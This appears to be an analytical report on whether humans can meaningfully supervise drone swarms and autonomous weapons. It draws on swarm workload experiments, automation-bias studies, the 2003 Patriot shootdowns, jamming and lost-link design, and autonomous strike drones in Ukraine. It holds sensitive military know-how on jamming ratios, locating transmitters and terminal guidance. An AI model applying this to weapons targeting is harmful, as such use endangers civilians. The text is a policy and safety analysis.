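A much larger figure comes from OFFSET, a programme in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed swarm tactics for towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They studied one team's final exercise, held at the US Army's Fort Campbell in November 2021. A "swarm commander" wearing a virtual-reality headset worked from a building at a mock town and sent out small drones and wheeled robots to find and secure a high-value target. On the main test days, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and at least 30 simulated ones.

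The commander wore sensors for heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software used the readings to estimate workload every five seconds. Over 12 shifts, 3.2 per cent of the 12,181 estimates crossed the overload threshold. The share rose to 16.2 per cent during the busiest 35 minutes, when visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles as possible in the air and on the streets.

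The commander could supervise so many vehicles by ordering "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building, while software chose suitable vehicles nearby and planned their routes. On the visitors' day, the plan that launched the swarm contained eight tactics, which is within the range of the smaller experiments, although dozens of vehicles were carrying them out. Supervising 100 independent machines would have been much harder. If each interaction took 15 seconds, the fan-out formula would require each machine to run unattended for almost 25 minutes, and the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

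Handling vehicles individually removed much of this advantage. One commander felt "red lined" when the software could not reliably choose the vehicles. In one such case, the commander had to select only simulated drones from a staging area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The longest overload of the exercise lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came while a commander was trying to get orders to 30 simulated vehicles through a failing system, so the number of machines was not the main cause.

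OFFSET is better evidence that one person can send out a swarm than that one person can judge what it does. Both commanders had spent four years helping to develop the system, and other team members changed batteries and watched for accidents. The targets were printed tags that the vehicles' cameras could read easily, so nobody had to decide whether a person was a fighter. Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload from a model because their eye tracker did not fit under the headset. They also did not compare the swarm's results with a smaller swarm's, so it is unclear whether the last 50 vehicles added anything.

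The commanders mostly worked without live video. The team had tried it in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was short and vehicles kept dropping out of contact. Adams and colleagues expect even a few video feeds to raise the workload. The lack of video may explain much of the gap between OFFSET and RoboLeader, whose users had to find every target on video. If a weapon's supervisor has to look at the target before approving a strike, the RoboLeader figures are probably the better guide.

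### Goals, plays and task lists

An interface can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time, shortening each interaction, or letting one interaction cover several machines. With any of these changes, the supervisor usually knows less about what each machine is doing.

Giving a machine a goal instead of a route mainly lengthens neglect time. A robot told only to reach a building can plan its own way around a parked truck, while one following waypoints may stop and wait for a person. But the supervisor no longer knows which way the robot will go. One OFFSET commander noted that the software's best path between two points sometimes took a vehicle around the whole town. A supervisor who sees that vehicle drive off in what looks like the wrong direction cannot easily tell whether it is taking a sensible detour or has a fault.

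A play is a pattern of behaviour, arranged in advance for people and machines, that the supervisor calls with one command. Adams, quoted by Oregon State University, compared the swarm commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments. The idea predates OFFSET. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) describes three experiments in which people played capture the flag with up to eight simulated robots against an equal number of opponents. They could call plays, set waypoints for individual robots, or do both, and the flexible interface improved the team's performance. The choice of controls matters because a play suits only the situations its designers had in mind.

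In OFFSET, commanders had no real way to change a mission plan through the headset once it was running. When new intelligence or an unexpected threat appeared, they wrote new orders themselves, and their workload tended to rise. Plays therefore save the most effort when events go as planned, but in combat the supervisor may need the time most when plans change. The National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018) records a similar point from Cummings, who described a small experiment with an Army drone. In it, supervisory control helped in normal conditions but could slow people down in a simulated accident, although it did no worse than manual control.

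Calling plays for groups can also hide the state of individual machines. On the visitors' day, the commander's longest overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds. It came after the busiest period, as the commander tried to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many the simulated enemy had disabled and how many needed new batteries. The interface made it easy to send out dozens of vehicles at once, but checking their status afterward still took a lot of work.

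Task managers are meant to reduce how much the supervisor has to remember. IMPACT, an American military testbed for controlling many kinds of uncrewed vehicles, has one that lists the jobs waiting for the supervisor and those waiting for the software. Each can take over jobs from the other under "working agreements" that the supervisor helps set in advance. After an interruption, the supervisor can check the list to see what was left unfinished. This could reduce the unnoticed problems that dominated Cummings and Mitchell's results. IMPACT's designers expected this benefit but had not yet tested it.

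A task list can be wrong or incomplete. IMPACT's software adds some of the tasks by reading chat messages, and its designers accept that it will sometimes make mistakes. A supervisor who works through the list efficiently may never notice a threat that nobody has mentioned in the chat. The list also shows that the software has taken a job, but not its full reasoning about how to do it.

### Three to eight drones, and an aircraft to fly

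For collaborative combat aircraft, Trevithick reports proposals of three to eight drones per crewed fighter. The lower figure is small compared with OFFSET, and the higher one is within the range for ground robots. But supervision was the main job of nearly everyone in these experiments. They sat at a desk or stood in a quiet room, and a minute of inattention did not put their own lives in danger.

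A fighter pilot also has to fly, watch the radar, talk to other aircraft and avoid being shot down. Suppose that this takes half of the pilot's time. In the earlier example, 37.5 seconds of each 75-second cycle are left for drones, enough for two instead of five. If the pilot's total workload is also capped at 70 per cent of the time, only 15 seconds are left, enough for one. To supervise three drones within both limits, the pilot would need each to work unattended for three and a half minutes at a time, and to supervise eight, almost ten minutes. These inputs are invented, and an order to a real drone may take much more or less than 15 seconds, but the example shows why a ratio that works for a dedicated operator cannot simply be applied to a pilot.

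The averages also make the pilot's job look easier than it is, because the demands are not independent. An enemy formation that appears ahead of the drones is a problem for all of them at once, and for the pilot's own aircraft. If five drones need 15 seconds each at the same moment, the last one waits a minute, and a jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres in that time. If a missile is heading for the fighter, the drones must wait until the pilot has dealt with it.

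Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that the cognitive load on operators in general is already "literally overwhelming" their ability to do everything asked of them in real time. With the drones, Cropsey said, "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". This is an official's judgement, not an experimental result, but it comes from the office that is buying the aircraft, which has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

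Cropsey wants the pilot to face a relatively simple set of decisions, and compared the ideal interface to a phone, which is enormously complex inside but easy to use. This seems right for navigation and formation flying, since a pilot loses little by not knowing how a drone holds its position. It is riskier for weapons, because the quickest way to simplify a decision to fire is to reduce it to one icon and one button. That shortens the interaction time and raises the calculated fan-out, but it also recreates the problem of a pilot approving a shot without knowing what the icon represents. If the pilot needs 20 seconds to check the evidence for each target, the interaction time must include those 20 seconds, and the pilot can supervise fewer armed drones.

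Fighter designers have faced this problem before. Penney (2022), in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, recalls that the designers of the F-4, an American fighter of the 1960s, feared that one person could not fly it and also manage its radar and missiles, so they added a second cockpit for someone to run the sensors and weapons. Better displays and processing later allowed the Air Force to return to a single pilot in the F-15. Penney, a former F-16 pilot, argues that the Air Force was neglecting this lesson by leaving pilots out of the drones' development, and wants the drone controls built into the fighter's software.

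China's plan to have the back-seater in a two-seat J-20 manage the drones is close to the F-4's solution. But a second person brings some extra work. In OFFSET's last shift, the two commanders ran the swarm together, each taking part of the town. One said this lowered the workload, but the other found it higher because there was more talk in the room and they had to work out which of them had caused what was happening near the boundary between their areas.

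## Do supervisors catch the machine's mistakes?

A supervisor with only one machine to watch, and enough time to watch it, can still miss its mistakes. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Psychologists have found this tendency even in people who had accurate instruments and knew how to read them, unlike a pilot with a single icon and two seconds, who has little evidence to overlook.

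### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the US Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to make soldiers vigilant at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question went to John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot air defence system since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) calls sustained vigilance hard mental work and thinks it unrealistic to expect it of people who monitor automated systems. Hours without incident dull their attention, and when something happens, they must first work out what the machine has been doing.

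People also lose skills they rarely use. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

Each correct output also gives the supervisor another reason not to check the next one. The Army was very pleased with Patriot's performance against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and Hawley thinks this led to unwarranted trust in its automatic mode. A more accurate machine can make people worse at catching its errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

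### Missed events and wrong advice

A supervisor makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, a drone's software may fail to mark a vehicle as an ambulance, and nobody looks at the video. A supervisor makes an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a shot at an airliner that the software has labelled a bomber. To avoid errors of commission, a supervisor has to check what the machine proposes. Avoiding errors of omission also requires watching everything else, which is the work the machine was supposed to take over.

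Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested how well people monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer's help. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), half of the 80 student volunteers had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and the other half had only the flight instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right. The students without the computer did better at monitoring. Those with it made two kinds of error: they missed events that it did not report, and they followed its advice even when the instruments contradicted it.

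Skitka's study for NASA, *Automation*, compared the same events with and without an aid and found that the aid modestly improved performance when it worked correctly. An aid can therefore be worth having if its failures are rare or do little harm, even though people handle those failures badly.

Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots trained on modern cockpits with airline-type automation failures, and some of the pilots later "remembered" confirming cues that had never appeared. A supervisor's sincere account of having checked a target may therefore be wrong.

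### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot fires missiles at aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, a person is in the loop for each engagement, while in automatic mode the person is only on the loop. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army used Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles, which leave little time for human decisions. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American units. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two were against friendly aircraft and killed three people.

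Just before three in the morning on 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's radar screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The crew sent the standard electronic challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), got no reply, and fired. The missile instantly killed both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator.

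The Patriot crew could check very little, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles by broad criteria that covered models worldwide, not just Iraq's, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them. One criterion was the lack of an IFF reply, so the missing reply gave the crew no independent confirmation. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic around them.

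The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds. The longer figure is probably more reliable, because the British investigators had the Tornado's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, and FlightGlobal also reports just under a minute. A minute might have been enough to radio the neighbouring battery, although the newly trained crew were watching up to 50 tracks. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

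After this, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq, on 2 April. Two Patriot batteries reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer supervising them from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement. But in automatic mode, the order allowed the first available launcher to fire. Two interceptors launched, and Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets, was killed. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the military's finding that the command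 post had violated procedures for readying the launchers.

US Central Command said that the batteries had mistaken the jet for a missile. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference instead created a false track where nothing was flying, and the interceptor, which has its own seeker, found the F/A-18 while searching for a ballistic missile. On either account, the standby rule failed because the director did not know, or forgot under pressure, which mode the batteries were in, so an order meant to give people more time to decide caused the interceptor to launch.

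Hawley and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory spent much of 2004 reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing specialists and watching Patriot crews train. They traced the accidents to decisions made long before the war. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the crews' training never included this information. The Army had also put inexperienced people in key positions, and its own board of inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills". Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had some stake in this explanation. But the British inquiry also blamed training, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, found that operators had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks.

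Automation bias explains only part of what happened. The Defense Science Board also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot accidents as one of four cases to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. A more sceptical crew might have waited before firing at the Tornado, but would still have had almost nothing to check the symbol against.

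### Testing civilians and cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. Participants learned to tell the two apart by features such as the shape of the tail. In each of ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to classify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct.

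People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a beginner's overconfidence in AI that fades with experience. The pattern supports their interpretation, but the rates measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them, since some changes were improvements. Participants also got only about 53 per cent right in untimed practice rounds, where guessing would have given 50, so many had little reason to prefer their own judgement.

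In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. The trials counted include those in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

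The cadets also paid attention to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the AI or analyst had supposedly had extensive testing and training, and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. That is encouraging, because a good supervisor should trust a proven system more than an unproven one. The civilians made almost no distinction, but the experiment does not show that military education explains the difference. The cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft in the practice rounds, at 77 per cent against 52, and took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but cadets may differ from civilians in other ways.

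Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is doubtful because the number of trials they counted roughly matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice in the design, which suggests they included rounds in which the person already agreed with the AI. Many of the "rejections" may therefore be cases in which people kept an answer that was already correct.

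Supervisors in combat would probably be worse than the cadets at catching errors. The cadets had to commit to their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a drone's display normally shows the label first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, so the cadets never saw the weeks of flawless performance that could make a supervisor complacent. The "AI" was only a description on a screen, so the experiment did not test whether arguments from a current model would mislead more people. It also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice.

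### How many errors get through

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 20 of them are wrong. A supervisor who catches 60 per cent of the errors stops 12 and lets 8 through. If the same supervisor wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the 980 sound proposals, the force loses 49 legitimate targets. The supervisor has cut the errors by more than half, but only about one in five of the 61 blocked proposals was wrong.

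These rates are invented, but they make it possible to see what happens when conditions change.

| Situation | Proposals | Wrong targets stopped | Wrong targets approved or let through | Sound targets lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to check everything | 1,000 | 12 | 8 | 49 |
| Time to check half, on the loop | 1,000 | 6 | 14 | about 25 |
| Time to check half, in the loop | 1,000 | 16 | 4 | about 515 |
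| Errors ten times rarer, same supervisor | 10,000 | 12 | 8 | 499 |
| Errors ten times rarer, trusting supervisor | 10,000 | 4 | 16 | about 50 |

If the supervisor has time to check only half of the proposals, the outcome depends mostly on what happens to the unchecked half. With a supervisor on the loop, those proposals go ahead, including ten wrong ones. With a supervisor in the loop, they wait, and the force loses more than half of its legitimate targets. A commander who cannot accept that loss will press the supervisor to approve faster, and the supervisor will then catch fewer mistakes per check.

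When errors are rarer, at one wrong proposal in 500, the same supervisor blocks more than 40 proposals for every error found. Colleagues will complain about the lost targets, and the supervisor will learn that doubts about the machine are nearly always wrong. The last row of the table assumes that the supervisor adapts, blocking only 0.5 per cent of sound proposals and catching 20 per cent of errors. In that case 1.6 wrong targets get through per 1,000 proposals, compared with 8 in the first row, but most of that safety comes from the much better software rather than the supervisor.

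Patriot's crews saw few real threats as well as few errors. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missile engagements amid some 41,000 coalition flights. If software mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all warnings would be false.

### Training, explanations, test cases and second checkers

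The Army changed Patriot training after 2003. Instructors added incidents like the shootdowns and taught operators to question the system's classifications. These changes make sense, but later test results were discouraging. Hawley wrote in 2007 that crews testing new Patriot software the year before still shot down simulated friendly aircraft "all-too-frequently". A decade later, he reported that similar errors still occurred when tests went off script and operators met situations they had not practised. He blamed short courses and a personnel system that moved people on before they became proficient. Crews skilled with their own system also need to train with other units. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly F/A-18 in December 2024, the Navy's investigation cited a lack of integrated training between the ship and its carrier group, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet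 Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

Telling people they are accountable seems to do little. In an experiment with pilots by Mosier and colleagues, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

Explanations have better experimental support. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people directed several uncrewed vehicles with help from a software agent, which recommended a main plan and an alternative for each mission. At the lowest level of transparency, people saw little more than the plans; higher levels added the agent's reasoning, then its predictions and uncertainty. People performed better as the agent showed more, without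 responding more slowly or reporting a higher workload. Chen and Barnes (2016), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency*, say that transparency also helped people match their trust to the agent's quality. A review of five such experiments by DST Group, part of Australia's defence department, found that showing an agent's reasoning generally helped.

Safety depends on whether people reject more of the wrong proposals, not just on whether they like or accept the agent. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* notes that people accept proposals more readily, and respond faster, when software processes information much as they do, which is useful only when the proposals are right. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes a more relevant experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated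 drone swarm. Trust based on the swarm's reliability made people depend on it more, while trust based on transparency led them to make more correct rejections.

An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The Patriot system could have truthfully displayed that the Tornado's track had the flight profile of an anti-radiation missile and had not answered the IFF challenge, and the crew would probably have fired with more confidence. A warning that the battery had no codes for the simpler IFF mode and no direct link to headquarters would have been more useful, because it would have shown the crew what nobody had checked. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs made people verify the output independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. Supervisors could, for example, classify a target themselves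 before seeing the machine's label, as the cadets did, although this would give up some of the machine's speed.

A military system could address the problem of rare errors by adding a few deliberately wrong proposals to the supervisor's queue, much as airport security systems project fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The supervisor would then have errors to find, and commanders could measure what share the supervisor catches instead of guessing. None of the Patriot studies or drone experiments described here tested this. It would be risky on a live weapon, because a false track and a misunderstood order were enough to launch the interceptors near Karbala. It would be safer in a simulator or in a system that can only propose targets, with software that removes the false ones before anyone can act on them.

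Adding a second checker would cut the number of wrong targets that get through from 8 of the 20 to about 3, if each person independently catches 60 per cent of errors and either can block a proposal. It would also nearly double the number of sound targets lost, to about 96. The calculation fails if both people rely on the same display. Near Karbala, two batteries and a command post all accepted that a missile was coming, but the command post was relying on the batteries' reports.

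A second checker therefore needs different information, and the Army tried to provide it by adding a coordination centre to the Patriot battalion's command post. The centre had more people and a wider air picture than the two operators in a battery's van. It took part in the 2006 test, in which crews kept hitting friendly aircraft, but the crews had trained badly for the test, so the result is weak evidence of what a well-prepared centre could do. In 2003 the Air Force had gone further and taken away the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no further friendly aircraft in that campaign, but it also launched no further missiles, and Iraq fired no missiles that would have tested whether approval could come in time.

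## What happens when the fight is too fast or the radio link is cut?

A supervisor's approval or veto is useful only if it reaches the weapon in time. The time to intervene runs from the supervisor's first chance to see a problem to the last moment it can be stopped. A supervisor who needs longer than that cannot prevent the mistake, however alert, expert and well informed they are.

### Working out the time to intervene

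Suppose a drone's software has labelled an airliner as an enemy bomber, and the drone will fire in 8 seconds unless its supervisor objects. The picture takes 1 second to reach the supervisor, who needs 3 seconds to notice the problem and 5 to judge that the label is wrong. The stop order takes another second to travel back, so it arrives after 10 seconds, 2 seconds after the missile has left.

The supervisor needed 8 seconds to notice and judge but had only 6, because the picture arrived at second 1 and the last useful order had to leave at second 7. The supervisor therefore could not veto in time, despite being on the loop throughout.

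| Arrangement | Supervisor's answer arrives after | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Drone fires at 8 seconds unless stopped | 10 seconds | The missile has already left |
| Drone waits for approval | 10 seconds | The supervisor refuses and the drone holds fire |
| Drone fires at 8 seconds unless stopped, with limits agreed before the flight | 6 seconds | The stop order arrives 2 seconds early |
| Drone fires at 8 seconds unless stopped, with an instant radio link | 8 seconds | The stop order arrives just as the missile leaves |

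Waiting for approval saves the airliner, but it also delays every justified shot by 2 seconds. A jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in that time, which a long-range missile can usually make up. A missile closing on a ship at 1,000 metres a second covers 2 kilometres, which may be the entire distance over which the ship's gun could have fired at it.

If limits are agreed before the flight, the supervisor only has to check whether a contact falls within them, which might take 1 second instead of 5. This saves no time when the limits do not cover the problem. For example, an airliner that has strayed from its route into the permitted area still needs the 5-second judgement.

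The supervisor's deadline can also come after launch. If a missile launched at second 8 flies for 20 seconds and can be redirected until the last 5, the supervisor has until second 23 to divert it, so the veto works again.

All these figures are invented, and real ones vary from moment to moment. If a supervisor typically takes 10 seconds, a 10-second countdown will be too short about half the time. The 3 seconds for noticing are probably the most optimistic figure, since problems nobody had noticed caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with four drones.

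### How jamming removes the supervisor

The radio accounts for only 2 of the 10 seconds, but without it the supervisor cannot veto anything. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies a link uses, so the receiver cannot pick out the signal. Noise at the supervisor's end blocks the picture the drone sends back. Noise at the drone's end blocks the supervisor's orders, so if the enemy jams only the drone, the supervisor may watch a mistake happen without being able to stop it.

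The strength of a radio signal in open air falls with the square of the distance. With the same transmitter, a supervisor 10 kilometres from the drone therefore delivers a signal 100 times stronger than one 100 kilometres away, and a jammer in a given spot needs 100 times the power to drown it out. In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Enemark (2025) gives this as an advantage of supervising a drone from a nearby fighter instead of by satellite from another continent. The shorter link also reduces the delay by as much as a few seconds. If a satellite route added 1.5 seconds each way, the 10 seconds in the example would become 13. Enemark points out that such delays matter most when a civilian enters the target zone after launch.

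The radio link becomes easier to jam as the drone flies ahead toward the enemy, which is what the force bought it to do. If the pilot is 40 kilometres behind the drone and a jammer of equal power is 10 kilometres in front of it, the jamming signal at the drone is 16 times stronger than the pilot's. Directional antennas and rapid frequency changes can make up some of that difference.

Transmitting can also give the team's position away. Two receivers set apart can each measure the direction of a signal, and the transmitter is where the two lines cross. A drone's video therefore helps the enemy find the drone, and the pilot's orders help the enemy find a stealth fighter. The enemy may also be able to watch the video. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Ukrainian drone's feed that Russian forces had intercepted. Narrow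 beams and short bursts reduce these risks, but a pilot trying to stay hidden may still prefer to switch the link off, which ends supervision without any jamming.

### What the machine does when the link fails

The lost-link behaviour that an operator programs before take-off usually takes one of four forms, which suit different tasks.

| Behaviour | Where it makes sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
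| Return | A scout with a safe route home | The enemy can end the mission just by jamming |
| Loiter | Short interruptions | The drone burns fuel while circling near the jammer |
| Continue | Mapping, supply runs, flying to a distant area | Nobody can tell the drone that the plan has changed |
| Finish an attack already ordered | A target that a person has just identified | Nobody can call the attack off |

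A drone that continues its mission after losing the radio link must navigate without it, and often without satellites too. Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026) reports that the best medium-range strike drones of Ukraine's special operations forces carry a backup system based on terrain matching, which compares the ground below with stored images. American industry developed this technique decades ago. It keeps the drone on course but does not assess whether the attack is still a good idea.

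The software also needs a rule for deciding that the link has failed. Radio links often drop out briefly, so designers allow some silence before the lost-link behaviour begins. If they allow 10 seconds, the drone in the example will fire at second 8 while its software still treats the link as working. A safer design would stop the countdown as soon as a regular signal from the supervisor went missing, which would change the weapon from on-the-loop to in-the-loop whenever nobody could reach it. However, an enemy could then keep the drone from firing by jamming the link, so a force that expects jamming everywhere would be reluctant to adopt this design.

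Drones in a swarm also depend on links to each other. Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) warn in *War Elephants* that a swarm that loses communication or members may degrade unpredictably, with drones attacking one another or targets that nobody designated. They recommend that the force detect this and disengage the affected weapons. Their evidence is an analogy with King Darius's elephants, which lost their handlers in battle in 331 BC and lashed out in all directions. The analogy identifies a possible failure but does not show how often a real swarm would fail this way.

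### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine jam so heavily that countless drones have crashed before reaching a target. A common remedy is terminal guidance, software that locks onto the camera image of a target the pilot has marked and steers the drone toward it for the last part of the flight, even if the pilot loses contact. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, reported that Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems, some of them in thousands of drones. A pilot with the call sign Mex told them that without terminal guidance his unit could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

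NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (October 2026) described a test of one of these drones, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot steered it toward an old car on a dirt road and selected the car on a monitor. A red flash showed that the drone had locked on, and the pilot let go of the stick. The onboard computer then flew the drone to the car, using a neural network that the makers had trained on hours of combat footage. The computer takes control for the last 500 metres.

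A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres. In that time, a bus could pull up beside the car, or the people in the car could get out with their hands up. The pilot might still be able to turn the drone away, but only if the link is working. Nearly every weapon involves some loss of control; nobody can recall a fired artillery shell, for example. A drone that locks on 500 metres from a target the pilot has just looked at leaves less to chance than many shells do.

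But if the pilot locked on from 2 kilometres away, the same drone would fly for 72 seconds before impact. The pilot would also see the target less clearly when marking it. Mex said that the software has its own memory bank of objects such as cars and motorcycles, and that if the pilot sets the marker two or three kilometres from a car, the drone will adjust to it. The software might therefore be determining which object the pilot meant. Ukraine maintains that a human must make every decision to strike, but a rough marker leaves part of that decision to recognition software.

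That software can also lose the target after a good lock. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last minute into a pile of debris. Both armies had trouble with such systems in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. A jammer cannot block the cable, so the pilot can keep watching and steering until impact, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

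Ukraine has given the software more tasks on longer flights. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) cites a Ukrainian ministry's description of drones that operators fly to a designated target grid, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. The software may therefore choose what to hit within the grid a person has chosen.

Russia appears to have gone further. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), relaying a New York Times investigation, says it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and each carried a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Investigators believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the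 station, where its software was to pick the final target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone's makers had trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get around a building and exploded nearby.

This account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage. Reporters saw the computers in two other drones, not in the one that killed the three people. But the missing antennas, the radio silence and the code on an unencrypted computer all indicate that nobody could have intervened once the drones were on their way. A lost-link setting would have made no difference, because the drones never had a link.

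Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. It may not have been the first time a drone chose whom to kill. Sizov (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник*, cites a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian developer describes a trial near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The drones lost contact when they entered a set area, then searched for targets and attacked. Destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers were later found there. This account is secondhand and comes from one developer, and nobody seems to have watched the attacks.

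### Limits fixed before launch

If nobody can reach a machine during the attack, supervision has to happen beforehand. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a new treaty to limit an autonomous weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and to restrict its use to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC would also ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to target humans directly.

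Limits on search area and time reduce the number of civilian vehicles a drone meets that it could mistake for targets. Suppose that a civilian lorry which the software would mistake for a rocket launcher passes through each square kilometre of countryside once every ten hours, on average. A drone that searches 4 square kilometres for ten minutes has about one chance in 15 of meeting such a lorry. A drone that searches 100 square kilometres for two hours will meet about 20 of them, because 25 times the area and 12 times the duration give 300 times the exposure. A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage when the other limits fail, so a drone that may attack only once can hit at most one of the 20 lorries.

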